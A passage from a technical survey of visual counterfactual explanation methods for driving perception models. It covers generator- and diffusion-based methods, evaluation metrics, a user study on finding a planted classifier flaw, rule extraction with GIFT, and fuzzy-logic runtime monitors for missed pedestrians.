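$$L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(G(z)), y'\big) + \lambda\, D(z, z_q)$$
The gradient passes back through the model and the generator, whose weights both stay fixed.
4. Decode the result. The image $G(z)$ is the counterfactual.

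The search can now reach only images the generator can produce, and a generator of street scenes is unlikely to have a code for a finely tuned pattern of noise. Distance is also now measured between codes instead of pixels. If one number in the code controls the brake lights, switching them off is a small change even though it alters hundreds of pixels. The quality of the explanation therefore depends heavily on how the generator organizes its code.

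### STEEX: new appearance, same layout

*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to complex driving scenes, after earlier work on simpler images such as small portraits. Its generator takes a segmentation map and codes for the appearance of each class. The search changes only the appearance codes, so a traffic light can lose its green color and a car's brake lights can come on, but no object can move, appear or disappear. Users can also restrict the search to chosen classes, for example to find out how the traffic lights alone would have to change.

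The supplement to *STEEX* gives examples for a model that decides whether the car can move forward. To change the decision from "move forward" to "stop", the search faded green traffic lights and switched on the brake lights of cars ahead. It also slightly altered the texture of the road, which may mean the model relies on a spurious correlation. Or the search may have found something close to an adversarial pattern there, because the road covers much of the image and its appearance code therefore influences many pixels at once.

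On BDD100K, the method changed the output for 99.5% of images. That figure alone says little about the explanations, since adversarial examples also succeed almost every time. Researchers therefore also report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the mean and covariance of the features that a pretrained network computes for them:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

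It is 0 if the two sets have the same statistics, so lower is better. STEEX scored 58.8.

STEEX's main weakness for driving is its fixed layout, because the right action often depends on where other road users are. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also points out that training the generator requires annotated segmentation maps, which are expensive, and that STEEX tends to change the appearance of an entire class, such as all the cars in the scene, when only one car matters.

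### OCTET: forty movable blobs

Zemni and colleagues, some of whom also worked on STEEX, replaced the generator with one based on BlobGAN. This generator represents a scene as 40 ellipses, called "blobs", on a canvas. Each blob $k$ has five spatial values $\phi_k$ (two for its centre, plus scale, aspect ratio and rotation) and a style vector $\psi_k$ for its appearance. Further layers turn the canvas into a 512 × 256 pixel image. A blob does not appear in the image if its scale is zero or negative, so the search can add or remove an object by changing one number.

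Nobody specifies what the blobs should represent. During training, which took 17 days on one high-end graphics processor, some blobs came to represent particular kinds of objects in particular places. To identify what each blob represents, the team removed one blob at a time and counted how many pixels of each class disappeared. Six of the 40 blobs very likely represent cars, including one for the car straight ahead and one for a car on the right.

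The distance treats every blob separately, and its position separately from its style:

$$D(z, z_q) = \sum_{k=1}^{40} \lVert \phi_k - \phi_k^q \rVert_1 + \lVert \psi_k - \psi_k^q \rVert_1$$

As in the two-input example, the L1 distance favours changing only a few things. The search might only move one car closer, or only switch on its brake lights.

Inversion turned out to be the hard part. An encoder network $E$ first guesses the blobs from the photograph. A second optimization then refines the guess by minimizing four terms:

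$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(G(z), x) + L_2(G(z), x) + L_2\big(h(G(z)), h(x)\big) + L_2(z, E(x))$$

The first term, LPIPS, is a perceptual distance that compares images using features from a pretrained network. The second term compares pixels. The third compares $h$, the activations in a late layer of the model under study, and the last keeps the code close to the encoder's estimate.

The third term matters most for the explanation. With all four terms, the model gave the same output for the reconstruction as for the photograph in 91.3% of cases. Without the third, this fell to 73.0%, although the reconstructions were about as good by FID (54.4 versus 53.3 with it) and LPIPS (0.415 versus 0.423). A reconstruction can therefore look just as faithful to a person and still change the model's output. Even with all four terms, the output changes for almost 9% of images before the search for a counterfactual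 begins, so comparing the photograph with the counterfactual would be misleading for those images.

It is generally safer to compare the counterfactual with the reconstruction than with the photograph, because most of the visible difference from the photograph comes from inversion. The reconstructions differ from the photographs by 0.423 in LPIPS, and the final counterfactuals by roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The team also found that without the last term, some objects vanished in the reconstruction, especially grey cars that blend into the road. A half-hidden pedestrian is smaller than a grey car, so anyone using such a method on a missed pedestrian should first check that the pedestrian still appears in the reconstruction.

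The team tested OCTET on a classifier with four yes-or-no outputs, one for each action in BDD-OIA. The search changed the output for about 80% to 100% of images, depending on $\lambda$. OCTET's FID was lower than STEEX's throughout, although OCTET used no segmentation maps. Much of this difference comes from its reconstructions, which had an FID of 53.3, against 60.2 for STEEX's. One counterfactual takes about 28 seconds in a batch of 16, and inversion takes up 85% of that time.

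The examples are mostly sensible. For "left", OCTET moved parked cars on the left closer or added a line on the road. For "forward" and "stop", the car ahead's distance and brake lights mattered. Users can also limit the search to particular objects by letting only those objects' blobs change. In one image, the car ahead seemed to be braking, but the model did not output "stop". Targeting that car showed that the output would have been "stop" if the car had been closer and its brake lights had stood out more. Targeting car blobs that were absent from the scene showed that the output would also have been "stop" if another vehicle had appeared with its brake lights on. Zemni and colleagues consider this unexpected and worth investigating. They also ran a user study of whether these images help people predict the model's output, which the next section discusses.

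OCTET can also explain perception models in the narrower sense, such as a segmentation model that marks the drivable road, with the driver's own lane and the neighbouring lanes as separate classes. The researchers edited the model's output map by hand, for example by deleting a side lane, and used a segmentation loss for $L_{\text{pred}}$. OCTET then searched for a scene that would make the model produce the edited map. The results suggest that the model treats a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line, especially if the lane is also hatched. When a car stands in a lane, the model can exclude the occupied part and keep the rest. These conclusions come from a handful of images, so they are hypotheses more than established rules.

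### SAFE: a saliency map decides where to edit

Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, object that methods like these search among features that people selected, so a closer counterfactual may exist elsewhere. Their generator receives the image together with a Grad-CAM saliency map $s$ and learns to produce a counterfactual directly, with no separate search for each image. A term in its training loss penalizes changes to pixels that the map marks as unimportant:

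$$\lVert (x - x') \odot (1 - s) \rVert_1$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In one example, the generator turned "stop" into "go" by fading out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turning a street sign into a green traffic light.

The method changed the model's output for 93.8% of images, against about 56% for two general image-translation networks. Comparing its FID of 28.45 with the much worse scores for OCTET and STEEX means little, because Samadi and colleagues copied those scores from papers that used larger images and a different decision model. The edits did not shrink when the penalty's weight was multiplied by five; the average pixel change rose from 0.021 to 0.026. If the saliency map highlights the wrong place, the counterfactual will tend to confirm the mistake.

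### Diffusion models and the problem of noisy images

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise in many small steps. To produce training material, one mixes a clean image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, for example, the image has half its original strength, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. A network learns to estimate the noise, from which one can compute a mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$ for a slightly cleaner image.

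A counterfactual method adds noise only part of the way, so that the layout of the scene survives, and then removes it again. At each step, it shifts the result in the direction that lowers the counterfactual loss $L$. Researchers call this guidance:

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big)$$

Starting the search from the original image with added noise avoids OCTET's troublesome inversion. But the gradient $\nabla L$ has to come from the model under study, which was trained on clean photographs, so its output and gradients are unreliable on a half-noisy image.

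DiME, a 2022 method by the same three researchers who wrote *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, solves this by running the remaining denoising to the end at every step. It then passes the clean result to the classifier and uses the resulting gradient for one step. If the process starts 60 steps from the clean image, a single counterfactual takes about $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ denoising steps.

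A cheaper solution estimates the clean image in one go by subtracting the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$:

$$\hat x = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

However, errors grow with the noise level. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise becomes an error of 0.17 in the pixel. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.04$, it becomes 0.49, about half the range from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

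Jeanneret and colleagues turned the problem around in their 2023 method, ACE. They attack the classifier on purpose, but put a filter $F$ in front of it that adds a little noise to the image and removes it again with a diffusion model:

$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(F(x')), y'\big) + \lambda\, D(x', x)$$

The filter removes the fine patterns of an ordinary adversarial example, so the attack succeeds only through changes that survive denoising. A second stage marks the regions that changed most, regenerates them, and restores the original pixels everywhere else.

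Jeanneret and colleagues checked the resulting explanations for two face classifiers in real life. The counterfactuals suggested that frowning makes the classifier label a person "old", and a photograph of the same person frowning did change the output from "young" to "old". This example involves only one person, but it tests the explanation more directly than an image-quality score does.

### Masks, speed and driving results

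A counterfactual with scattered changes can be impossible to interpret. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that a recent method altered until the classifier output "bulbul". The method had changed the bird's head, its feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change was responsible. The paper's method allows changes only inside a region fixed in advance, such as the head. If the output changes, the cause must lie in that region, although the edit may still combine several features within it. A user can choose the region, or the method can select it from a saliency map, adding up the map's values over square cells to avoid picking scattered single pixels.

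A region fixed in advance may fit badly once the image starts to change. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore recomputes the region at every denoising step from the classifier's gradients. For driving scenes, it lets only the 10% of pixels with the largest gradients change in the noisy image, and only the top half of those change in the clean estimate that goes to the classifier. It widens both regions slightly to avoid ragged edges. The method computes the clean estimate with the one-step formula, so the number of denoising steps grows linearly with the length of the process instead of quadratically.

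An experiment on faces shows why the masks are needed. With the one-step estimate alone, the method changed the output for only 55.2% of images, and FID was 95.76. Stronger guidance changed the output for 100% of images but left visible artefacts, with an FID of 15.94. Adding the masks lowered FID to 0.71 and kept the success rate at 100%. On faces, the method runs more than 30 times as fast as DiME and needs about a tenth of the memory of ACE.

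The table shows results for a classifier that chooses between moving forward and slowing down. Unlike the other methods, TiME (2024) uses a large text-to-image model and doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. "Split FID" is explained below, and a dash means no figure is available.

| Method | BDD100K: FID | Split FID | Success (%) | BDD-OIA: FID | Split FID | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
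| STEEX | 58.8 | – | 99.5 | – | – | – |
| DiME | 7.94 | 11.40 | 90.5 | 13.70 | 26.06 | 91.7 |
| ACE | 1.02 | 6.25 | 99.9 | 2.09 | 22.13 | 99.9 |
| TiME | 51.5 | 76.18 | 81.8 | – | – | – |
| MaskDiME | 3.19 | 7.85 | 100 | 5.43 | 23.38 | 100 |

The FID column exaggerates the progress since STEEX. ACE copies most pixels from the original photograph, and FID then compares the result with a set that includes that photograph, so a low value is almost guaranteed. STEEX has to regenerate the entire image. To address this bias, Jeanneret and colleagues proposed split FID, which compares counterfactuals from one half of the dataset with photographs from the other half. On BDD-OIA, ACE beats DiME by a factor of more than six on ordinary FID but by only 15% on split FID. The DiME figures come from Jeanneret and colleagues' own rerun, since the original work on DiME covered only faces.

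ACE has slightly better image scores than MaskDiME, but its explanations aren't necessarily better. Guo and colleagues show driving scenes in which MaskDiME changes the colour of a traffic light more clearly than ACE does. Very small edits score well on proximity and realism but can be hard for a person to see. TiME's results suggest that an outside assessor without access to the model's gradients might have to accept a lower success rate and much worse image quality.

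*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops the sequence of falling noise levels. It mixes 60% image with 40% noise once, then edits this noisy version up to 15 times at the same noise level. A network trained to predict the clean image in a single pass avoids both DiME's long inner loop and the errors of the one-step formula. Once the method opens a region for editing, that region stays open, so half-finished changes aren't lost.

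The method also weakens the guidance as the image gets closer to the target output and stops once the target's probability reaches 85%. In an experiment on faces, switching off the early stop left the success rate at 99.9% but worsened FID from 1.98 to 3.47. Stopping early also keeps the change closer to the smallest possible, although 85% is still well past the decision boundary. FiRe produced 1,000 face counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe on faces and on chest X-rays, where it removed pacemakers, but not on driving scenes. The X-ray images were larger than the usual driving images, so resolution shouldn't be an obstacle, but streets with many objects may be harder to handle.

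### Naming the change in advance

All these methods produce a picture, and someone still has to put the difference into words. C-VCE, the method of Oueslati and colleagues, starts from the words. It builds a concept bottleneck into the diffusion model itself, so a user can set a concept such as "smiling" from 0 to 1 and let the model redraw the image accordingly. To strengthen the edit, the method predicts the noise twice, once with the chosen concepts $c'$ and once without intervention, and exaggerates the difference:

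$$\hat\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(z_t, c') - w\,\epsilon(z_t)$$

For instance, with $w = 3$ and predictions of 0.5 and 0.4, the method uses 0.8. It changes the image inside a mask computed from a classifier's gradients and keeps the original everywhere else.

On the CelebA face dataset, the edits changed the output in 97.9% of cases, compared with 99.8% for an earlier diffusion method, but altered the pixels 31% less on average. A face detector failed on 2.4% of the new images, against 3.8% for the earlier method. There are no driving results yet.

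Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women with both methods, a combination that is rare in CelebA. The earlier method achieved the target classification in 75% of cases, often by adding unconvincing facial hair, while C-VCE did so in only 1.3% and mostly left the face as it was. The researchers regard C-VCE's behaviour as faithful to the data distribution. For a driving model, however, rare combinations such as a pedestrian on a motorway are often the ones an engineer needs to examine. If a generator doesn't produce such a scene, it can't show how the perception model would respond to it. OCTET and the other generators learn from the same kind of data, so they probably share this limitation to some degree.

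In C-VCE, the user picks the concept, and the experiment shows whether changing it is enough to change the classifier's output. This is closer to a controlled test of one hypothesis than to a search for whatever matters most. The two approaches could work well together, since an open search could find a possible cause and a concept edit could then test it.

### From whole-image decisions to a missed pedestrian

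Apart from OCTET's test on drivable road, the driving results above explain classifiers that make one decision for the whole image. An object detector needs a different $L_{\text{pred}}$. For a missed pedestrian with true box $b_0$, one could again use the detector's raw boxes and reward the best combination of overlap and score for the class "person":

$$L_{\text{pred}}(x') = -\ln \max_{(b,\,\text{person},\,s)} \mathrm{IoU}(b, b_0)\, s$$

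If the best raw box overlaps the pedestrian by 0.8 and has a score of 0.1, the loss is 2.53. Raising the score to 0.6 would lower the loss to 0.73. OCTET's segmentation experiment suggests that such a substitution can work, since the rest of the procedure stays the same.

The search may find a useless answer. The easiest way to make a detector output "person" at a given spot is to paint a fully visible person there, in front of the van. This satisfies the objective but doesn't explain why the detector missed the half-hidden pedestrian. The engineer would have to limit the search to changes that leave the pedestrian in place, such as moving the van or changing the coat's colour or the light. STEEX could change the coat but not move the van. OCTET could in principle move the van, but it has only 40 blobs for an entire street, so a partly visible pedestrian may not have their own.

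In a lidar scan, moving the van half a metre changes which laser pulses reach the pavement behind it, so a realistic edit has to add the points that the van no longer hides. In video, the edit has to stay consistent from frame to frame, or the model may respond to flicker instead of the intended change.

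## Judging whether a counterfactual explains the model

A counterfactual can be a realistic street scene that changes the model's output and still mislead an engineer about why the model missed a pedestrian. Papers on counterfactual methods usually report some of the following measures, but a method can do well on all of them without producing a useful explanation.

| Measure | What it calculates | What it misses |
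|---|---|---|
| Success rate | share of images whose edited version gets the target output | whether the edit reflects the model's usual behaviour |
| Distance, often LPIPS | how different the edited image looks from the original | which change is easiest to understand |
| Realism, usually FID | how well a set of edited images matches a set of photographs | one impossible scene among many good ones |
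| Sparsity | number of objects or attributes that changed | changes that nobody counts, such as road texture |
| Diversity | average distance between several counterfactuals for one image | whether they show different causes or only different skies |

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that research on image counterfactuals has concentrated on realism and small changes. They object that explaining a model is a different task from editing images well, so a crude image that exposes a model's reliance on the background is more useful than a polished one that doesn't. They also doubt that the smallest change is always best. If a photograph lies almost on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", a faint change to unrelated pixels is enough to change the output, but a clear change to the mouth would be easier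 to understand.

Distance measures can also favour one kind of explanation over another. Zemni and colleagues note that LPIPS penalizes changes in layout disproportionately, so moving a car counts as a much larger change than switching on its brake lights. People also don't always prefer the closest counterfactual. In a pilot study with 20 crowd-workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that their preferred counterfactual matched the closest one in only 63.81% of cases. That work is about decisions such as credit applications, where people care how much effort a change would take, so the figure may not apply to street scenes.

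### Why a high success rate proves little

A counterfactual search is designed to change the model's output, so its success rate mostly measures how well the optimizer works. Suppose one classifier correctly predicts whether the car can turn right, and a second makes the same predictions except that it also outputs "cannot turn right" whenever there is a car on the left. A method that always adds a lorry blocking the right-hand lane would have a 100% success rate on both classifiers, and a good FID if the lorries looked real, but an engineer couldn't use its counterfactuals to tell the flawed classifier from the sound one.

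OCTET's reconstruction alone changes the model's output for almost 9% of images, before the search for a counterfactual begins. A method that only reconstructed images would therefore have some success without explaining anything about the model.

### Faults in the edited picture

Running the model on the photograph, the unedited reconstruction and the counterfactual shows how much of the change in score comes from reconstruction errors. If the probability of "can turn right" is 0.90, 0.55 and 0.30 respectively, the reconstruction caused 0.35 of the total drop of 0.60, and the edit caused only 0.25. Zemni and colleagues also ran searches on images made by the generator, which need no reconstruction. The changes were satisfactorily sparse, so the search itself seems to add few unnecessary changes.

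It is harder to notice when the generator cannot draw the decisive feature. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) note in *GIFT* that neither STEEX nor ACE can show whether an object's position matters. If a model's output depended on both the distance and the brake lights of the car ahead, STEEX would show only the brake lights, and a user might conclude that distance doesn't matter. Zablocki and colleagues suggest combining several counterfactual methods. A more direct check is to compare the model's outputs on two real frames that differ mainly in the suspected feature, then test whether the generator can reproduce both frames.

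Generators also learn which things occur together. If wet roads in the training data usually appear with headlights on, an edit that makes the road wet may switch on the headlights too. Restricting the edit to one region helps to separate such changes. When Sobieski and colleagues limited the edits of their jay photograph to the head, the classifier's output changed to "bulbul". The same happened when they limited the edits to the body, so either change was enough. In the road example, the engineer would allow changes only to the road surface. If the output then stayed the same, the search would have found no change to the road that was enough by itself to change the output.

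An edited scene can also be physically impossible, for example if a car casts no shadow or overlaps the car next to it. Such errors barely affect FID because it compares statistics over whole sets of images. Bender and colleagues' argument implies that such an image can still expose a flaw, but it is poor evidence of how the model behaves on a road, since the model may have responded to the missing shadow. Someone should check shadows, overlaps and object sizes, then recreate the change in a simulator or a staged photograph, as Jeanneret and colleagues did with the frowning face.

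### Other changes that would have worked

If the flawed turn-right classifier described earlier outputs "cannot turn right" whenever there is a car on either side, then adding a car on the left or the right of an empty road would change its output. The search returns whichever change is smaller. If that is the car on the right, the counterfactual is correct and looks sensible, but it doesn't reveal the flaw.

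Searching in the opposite direction can help because, if an image has cars on both sides, the search has to remove both to get "can turn right", so the result points to both causes. Repeating the search also helps, but a new random seed may lead to the same answer. Bender and colleagues' method, SCE, therefore locks whatever an earlier search changed. In their illustration, a model responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. After one search has removed the bow tie, the next has to leave the tie in place and removes the hat instead. They usually look for only one or two counterfactuals per image because few distinct ones exist.

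### Causes that don't hold up

Even a search restricted to realistic images can find a counterfactual that depends on an accidental irregularity in the model's response. Suppose an edit gradually brightens a brake light. At 50% of full brightness, the probability of "stop" is 0.45. At 52% it jumps to 0.55, but at 54% it falls to 0.40 and stays there up to full brightness. A search that ended at 52% would suggest that brightening the brake light makes the model predict "stop", although the model doesn't predict "stop" when the light is fully lit.

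The remedy is to continue the edit well past the point where the output changes. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (2026) describes a related approach that changes a property in steps, measures how strongly the output responds and tests whether the response is statistically significant. SCE instead follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the model and checks the original model's output to decide when to stop. The final image therefore changes the original model's output, but the smoothed copy determined which edit the search found.

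When a counterfactual differs from the original image in several ways, viewers may settle on the cause they already suspected, a confirmation bias that Sobieski and colleagues warn about. The best check is to state the suspected cause as a rule and make only that change to new images.

### OCTET's user study

Zemni and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help people understand a classifier that decides whether the car can turn right. They deliberately introduced a flaw by labelling training images that showed vehicles on the left as "cannot turn right". They randomly assigned 40 volunteers familiar with deep learning to two groups of 20, and the volunteers took part through an online form.

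All participants first saw 16 images with the classifier's outputs, and one group also saw an OCTET counterfactual for each. Both groups then guessed the classifier's outputs for 12 new images, without seeing counterfactuals. According to the supplement by Zemni and colleagues, each set contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs of both kinds, so a participant who judged every road perfectly but knew nothing about the classifier would score 50%. Five versions of the form used different images, so the result doesn't depend on a single selection.

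The group with counterfactuals guessed 70% of the outputs correctly, an average of 8.4 out of 12. The control group guessed 52.5% correctly, an average of 6.3 out of 12 (t-test, p = 0.0028). Participants then explained their answer for one more image and described any particular or unexpected behaviour they had noticed. Zemni and colleagues counted everyone who used the word "left" as having found the flaw. This was 65% of the group with counterfactuals and none of the control group, some of whom blamed yellow lane markings instead.

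This is good evidence that the counterfactuals helped people find this flaw. With only 20 people per group, the 95% confidence intervals for the share who found it are wide, at about 43% to 82% with counterfactuals and 0% to 16% without, but they don't overlap. Why the counterfactuals helped is less clear. Each one is an extra image with a known output, so the group given them effectively saw 32 labelled images, while the control group saw 16. Giving the control group 16 more photographs with the opposite output would have shown how much of the gain came from seeing more examples.

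The study also tested only one flaw, which was fairly easy to detect because OCTET's generator draws and moves cars well and participants could name the flaw in one word. They would probably find it harder to spot a reliance on road texture or a weakness with small, half-hidden pedestrians. No participant saw counterfactuals for a classifier without the flaw, so the study doesn't show how often people would report a problem that doesn't exist. Counting the word "left" is also a crude measure, since it would include someone who wrote that the left lane was free.

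The seven people (35%) who missed the flaw had just studied 16 counterfactuals, and their form included an explicit question about problems. Zemni and colleagues conclude that people can miss a flaw that is visible in the images. They therefore criticize benchmarks in which another network, rather than a person, checks whether counterfactuals reveal a planted bias. Using several reviewers should help. If three reviewers each had an independent 35% chance of missing the flaw, all three would miss it about 4% of the time. In practice, the figure would be higher because reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

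### Other studies with people, and with language models

In an earlier experiment, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019, *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*) found that people learned to tell bird species apart better when their training included counterfactuals as well as ordinary examples. This shows that counterfactuals can draw attention to relevant details, but the experiment didn't teach participants about a model's flaws.

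*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) lets participants edit a bird photograph themselves, through six menus, and see how the prediction and its explanation change. An engineer with a similar tool for street scenes could test a suspicion immediately, although people may only test what they already suspect.

Studies with people are hard to scale, so researchers have begun asking large language models (LLMs) instead to predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that LLMs can make these predictions without using the explanations. For instance, an LLM might judge for itself whether the road is clear, and its answer would often match the output of a good driving model. OCTET's balanced selection of images guards against this, because that strategy would score only about 50%.

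### From many counterfactuals to a tested rule

One can claim that a model generally refuses to turn right because of cars on the left only after finding a pattern across many images and testing it. *Explaining in Style* (2021) took an early step by searching a generator's latent code for attributes that affect a classifier on many images. Its method picks the attribute with the largest effect, sets aside the images that attribute explains, and repeats the search on the rest.

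GIFT, from the car-parts supplier Valeo, produces rules in words. Zablocki and colleagues applied it to the same flawed classifier as in OCTET's user study, in five stages:

1. OCTET generates counterfactuals for about 150 images.
2. A vision-language model describes the differences within each pair, such as a car appearing in the left lane.
3. An LLM reads all the descriptions and proposes concepts that might explain the output.
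4. The method checks how strongly each concept correlates with the output, then adds or removes the most promising ones in other images and measures the effect.
5. Users can combine concepts and test the combinations in the same way.

The test in stage 4 uses the causal concept effect. Let $x^+$ be an image with the concept and $x^-$ the same image without it, where one of the two is the original and the other is edited. If the classifier's output $f$ is 1 for "cannot turn right" and 0 otherwise, the effect over a set of images $X$ is

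$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \frac{1}{|X|}\left|\sum_{x \in X} \big(f(x^+) - f(x^-)\big)\right|$$

For example, if the concept changes the output to "cannot turn right" in 95 of 200 images and to "can turn right" in 5, the effect is $(95 - 5)/200 = 45\%$. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so a concept that affects the output differently across scenes can score close to zero.

The LLM proposed 13 concepts for the driving classifier, including wet roads, many streetlights and a bright dashboard. Three passed the correlation filter. Correlation is measured as the mutual information between the concept and the output, divided by the concept's entropy.

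| Concept | Correlation with the output (%) | Causal effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 7.7 | 51 |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 10.3 | 45 |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 14.0 | 27 |

The list includes the planted flaw, which has a large effect. Of the three concepts, the one with the strongest correlation has the smallest effect, so ranking them by correlation alone would have been misleading.

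This result depended on the counterfactuals. An LLM that was told only the classifier's task and asked what biases the classifier might have listed 15 possibilities, from weather to bicycle lanes, but not cars on the left. Describing each image separately, rather than the differences within pairs, also failed to reveal the flaw, though this comparison used a different captioning model, which may have contributed. The method needed at least 20 pairs to find the flaw reliably, because the descriptions were noisy and sometimes included changes that weren't there.

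The exact percentages are harder to interpret. Zablocki and colleagues also tested GIFT on 12 classifiers trained to apply known rules, such as "contains a cyan object", to computer-generated images of simple objects. GIFT ranked the right rule first for 11 of them. For the last one, "red metal object", the team had to combine two partial rules by hand. These classifiers were 96% to 99% accurate, so with perfect edits the right rules should have scored close to 100%, but they scored between 24% and 72%. This suggests that the editing model often failed to add or remove the concept cleanly. The 45% for left-lane traffic may therefore understate the flaw.

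Irrelevant concepts such as "cube" still scored around 10% in some of these tests, perhaps because the added object sometimes happened to have the decisive colour or material. A small effect therefore means little without a baseline. In an experiment on faces, adding or removing glasses had an effect of 10.5% on a classifier's "old" or "young" output, which the team attributed to a bias in the data. They may be right, but an effect of that size is weak evidence by itself.

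The order of the top two driving concepts is also uncertain. If the team used 200 images, as it did for faces, the standard error of each effect is at least 3.5 percentage points, so 51% and 45% are too close to rank. The two concepts also overlap because adding dense traffic will often put cars in the left lane. Adding cars only on the left, then only on the right, would distinguish the flaw from the legitimate reason not to turn.

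Slides for the talk *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) list "bias detection" as 0% for OCTET's control group, 65% for the group with counterfactuals and 100% for GIFT. The GIFT figure isn't comparable with the other two, which are shares of participants. The 2024 paper on GIFT reports no user study, so the 100% presumably means that the flaw appeared in GIFT's output.

In the version published in 2026, Zablocki and colleagues write that the verification stage ensures the explanations are faithful to the model's reasoning. This claim is too strong, because the edits in this stage come from another generative model, which can also produce unrealistic scenes or change several things at once. A useful control would be to repaint the same part of the left lane without adding a car. If that changed the output nearly as often, the classifier would be responding to the repainting.

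The same procedure could test an explanation for a missed pedestrian. If counterfactuals suggest that a detector misses half-hidden people in dark coats, an engineer could lighten the coats in a few hundred new images and count how many more people the detector finds. As a control, the engineer would repaint the coats in their original colour.

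## Using explanations in tests and runtime monitors

Engineers can also build explanation methods into automatic checks, so that nobody has to inspect every explanation by hand. Some checks run before release, on recorded or simulated scenes. Others, called runtime monitors, run beside the model in the vehicle and raise an alarm when an output looks wrong. The vehicle might respond by slowing down.

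### A leg without a person

If a detector's activations represent a leg in a place where the detector reports no person, it has probably missed someone. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, turned this idea into a rule that a computer can check at every pixel $p$:

$$\text{BodyPart}(p) \rightarrow \text{Person}(p)$$

The left side comes from probes on the detector's activations, which produce masks for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. The right side comes from the detector's output, with each pixel inside a person box given that box's score. The check adds very little computation.

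In ordinary logic, both sides must be either true or false, so someone has to choose a threshold. Fuzzy logic works directly with values between 0 and 1. Let $a$ be the value for "body part" and $b$ the value for "person". Two common versions of the implication, named after the logicians Łukasiewicz and Gödel, are

$$T_{\text{Ł}} = \min(1,\; 1 - a + b), \qquad T_{\text{G}} = \max(1 - a,\; b)$$

and the alarm is $1 - T$. Suppose the pedestrian behind the van has a visible leg, so that one pixel has $a = 0.9$, but the best person box there scores only $b = 0.2$. Then

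$$T_{\text{Ł}} = 1 - 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3, \qquad T_{\text{G}} = \max(0.1,\, 0.2) = 0.2$$

and the alarms are 0.7 and 0.8.

The choice of formula matters more where both values are small. Another version of Gödel's implication gives 1 if $a \le b$ and $b$ otherwise. For the pixel above, it also gives 0.2. But for a patch of empty sky with $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.01$, it gives a truth value of 0.01 and so an alarm of 0.99, whereas $T_{\text{G}}$ gives an alarm of 0.02. Formulas of this kind caused many false alarms in the team's preliminary tests, so the main experiments avoided them.

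To decide whether a whole image is suspicious, the monitor averages the alarm over windows of 33 × 33 pixels, roughly the height of a head, and takes the highest average. A single noisy pixel then has little effect.

### How many errors the rule finds

The team tested the rule on photographs from MS COCO, using Mask R-CNN and a smaller detector, EfficientDet D1. They counted an image as faulty if people the detector missed filled at least half of some window. For EfficientDet, at one alarm threshold, the rule flagged at least 98% of the faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct. At a much stricter threshold, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but the rule might flag only 10% of the faulty images.

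The first result is much less impressive than it sounds, because a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would probably have done about as well. The paper reports F10 scores, which weight recall far more heavily than precision, and the best score for EfficientDet is 0.993 for all six versions of the rule. A monitor that always raised an alarm would get the same score if about 58% of the images were faulty. The paper gives a rate of 27.7%, but that rate fits the scores for Mask R-CNN and is incompatible with those for EfficientDet. With 580 faulty images in 1,000, the sensitive setting would find 568 of them and could also flag about 379 of the 420 images without faults.

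The strict setting is more informative. It would find about 58 of the 580 faulty images with only three false alarms. That is too few for a vehicle to rely on, but the setting is useful for choosing images for an engineer to inspect.

AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, supports the same conclusion. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty image gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. The rule scored up to 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN. Fuzzy logic helped mainly when the threshold was untuned. At the default threshold of 0.5, it raised the F1 score for EfficientDet from 0.42 to as much as 0.59, but with the best threshold for each version, the difference was less than 0.01.

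Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid also looked at the images that broke the rule most clearly. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box when an object in front of a person made them appear split in two, and it confused people with animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Developers could use these findings to decide what to add to the training data. False alarms do little harm here because a person checks each image.

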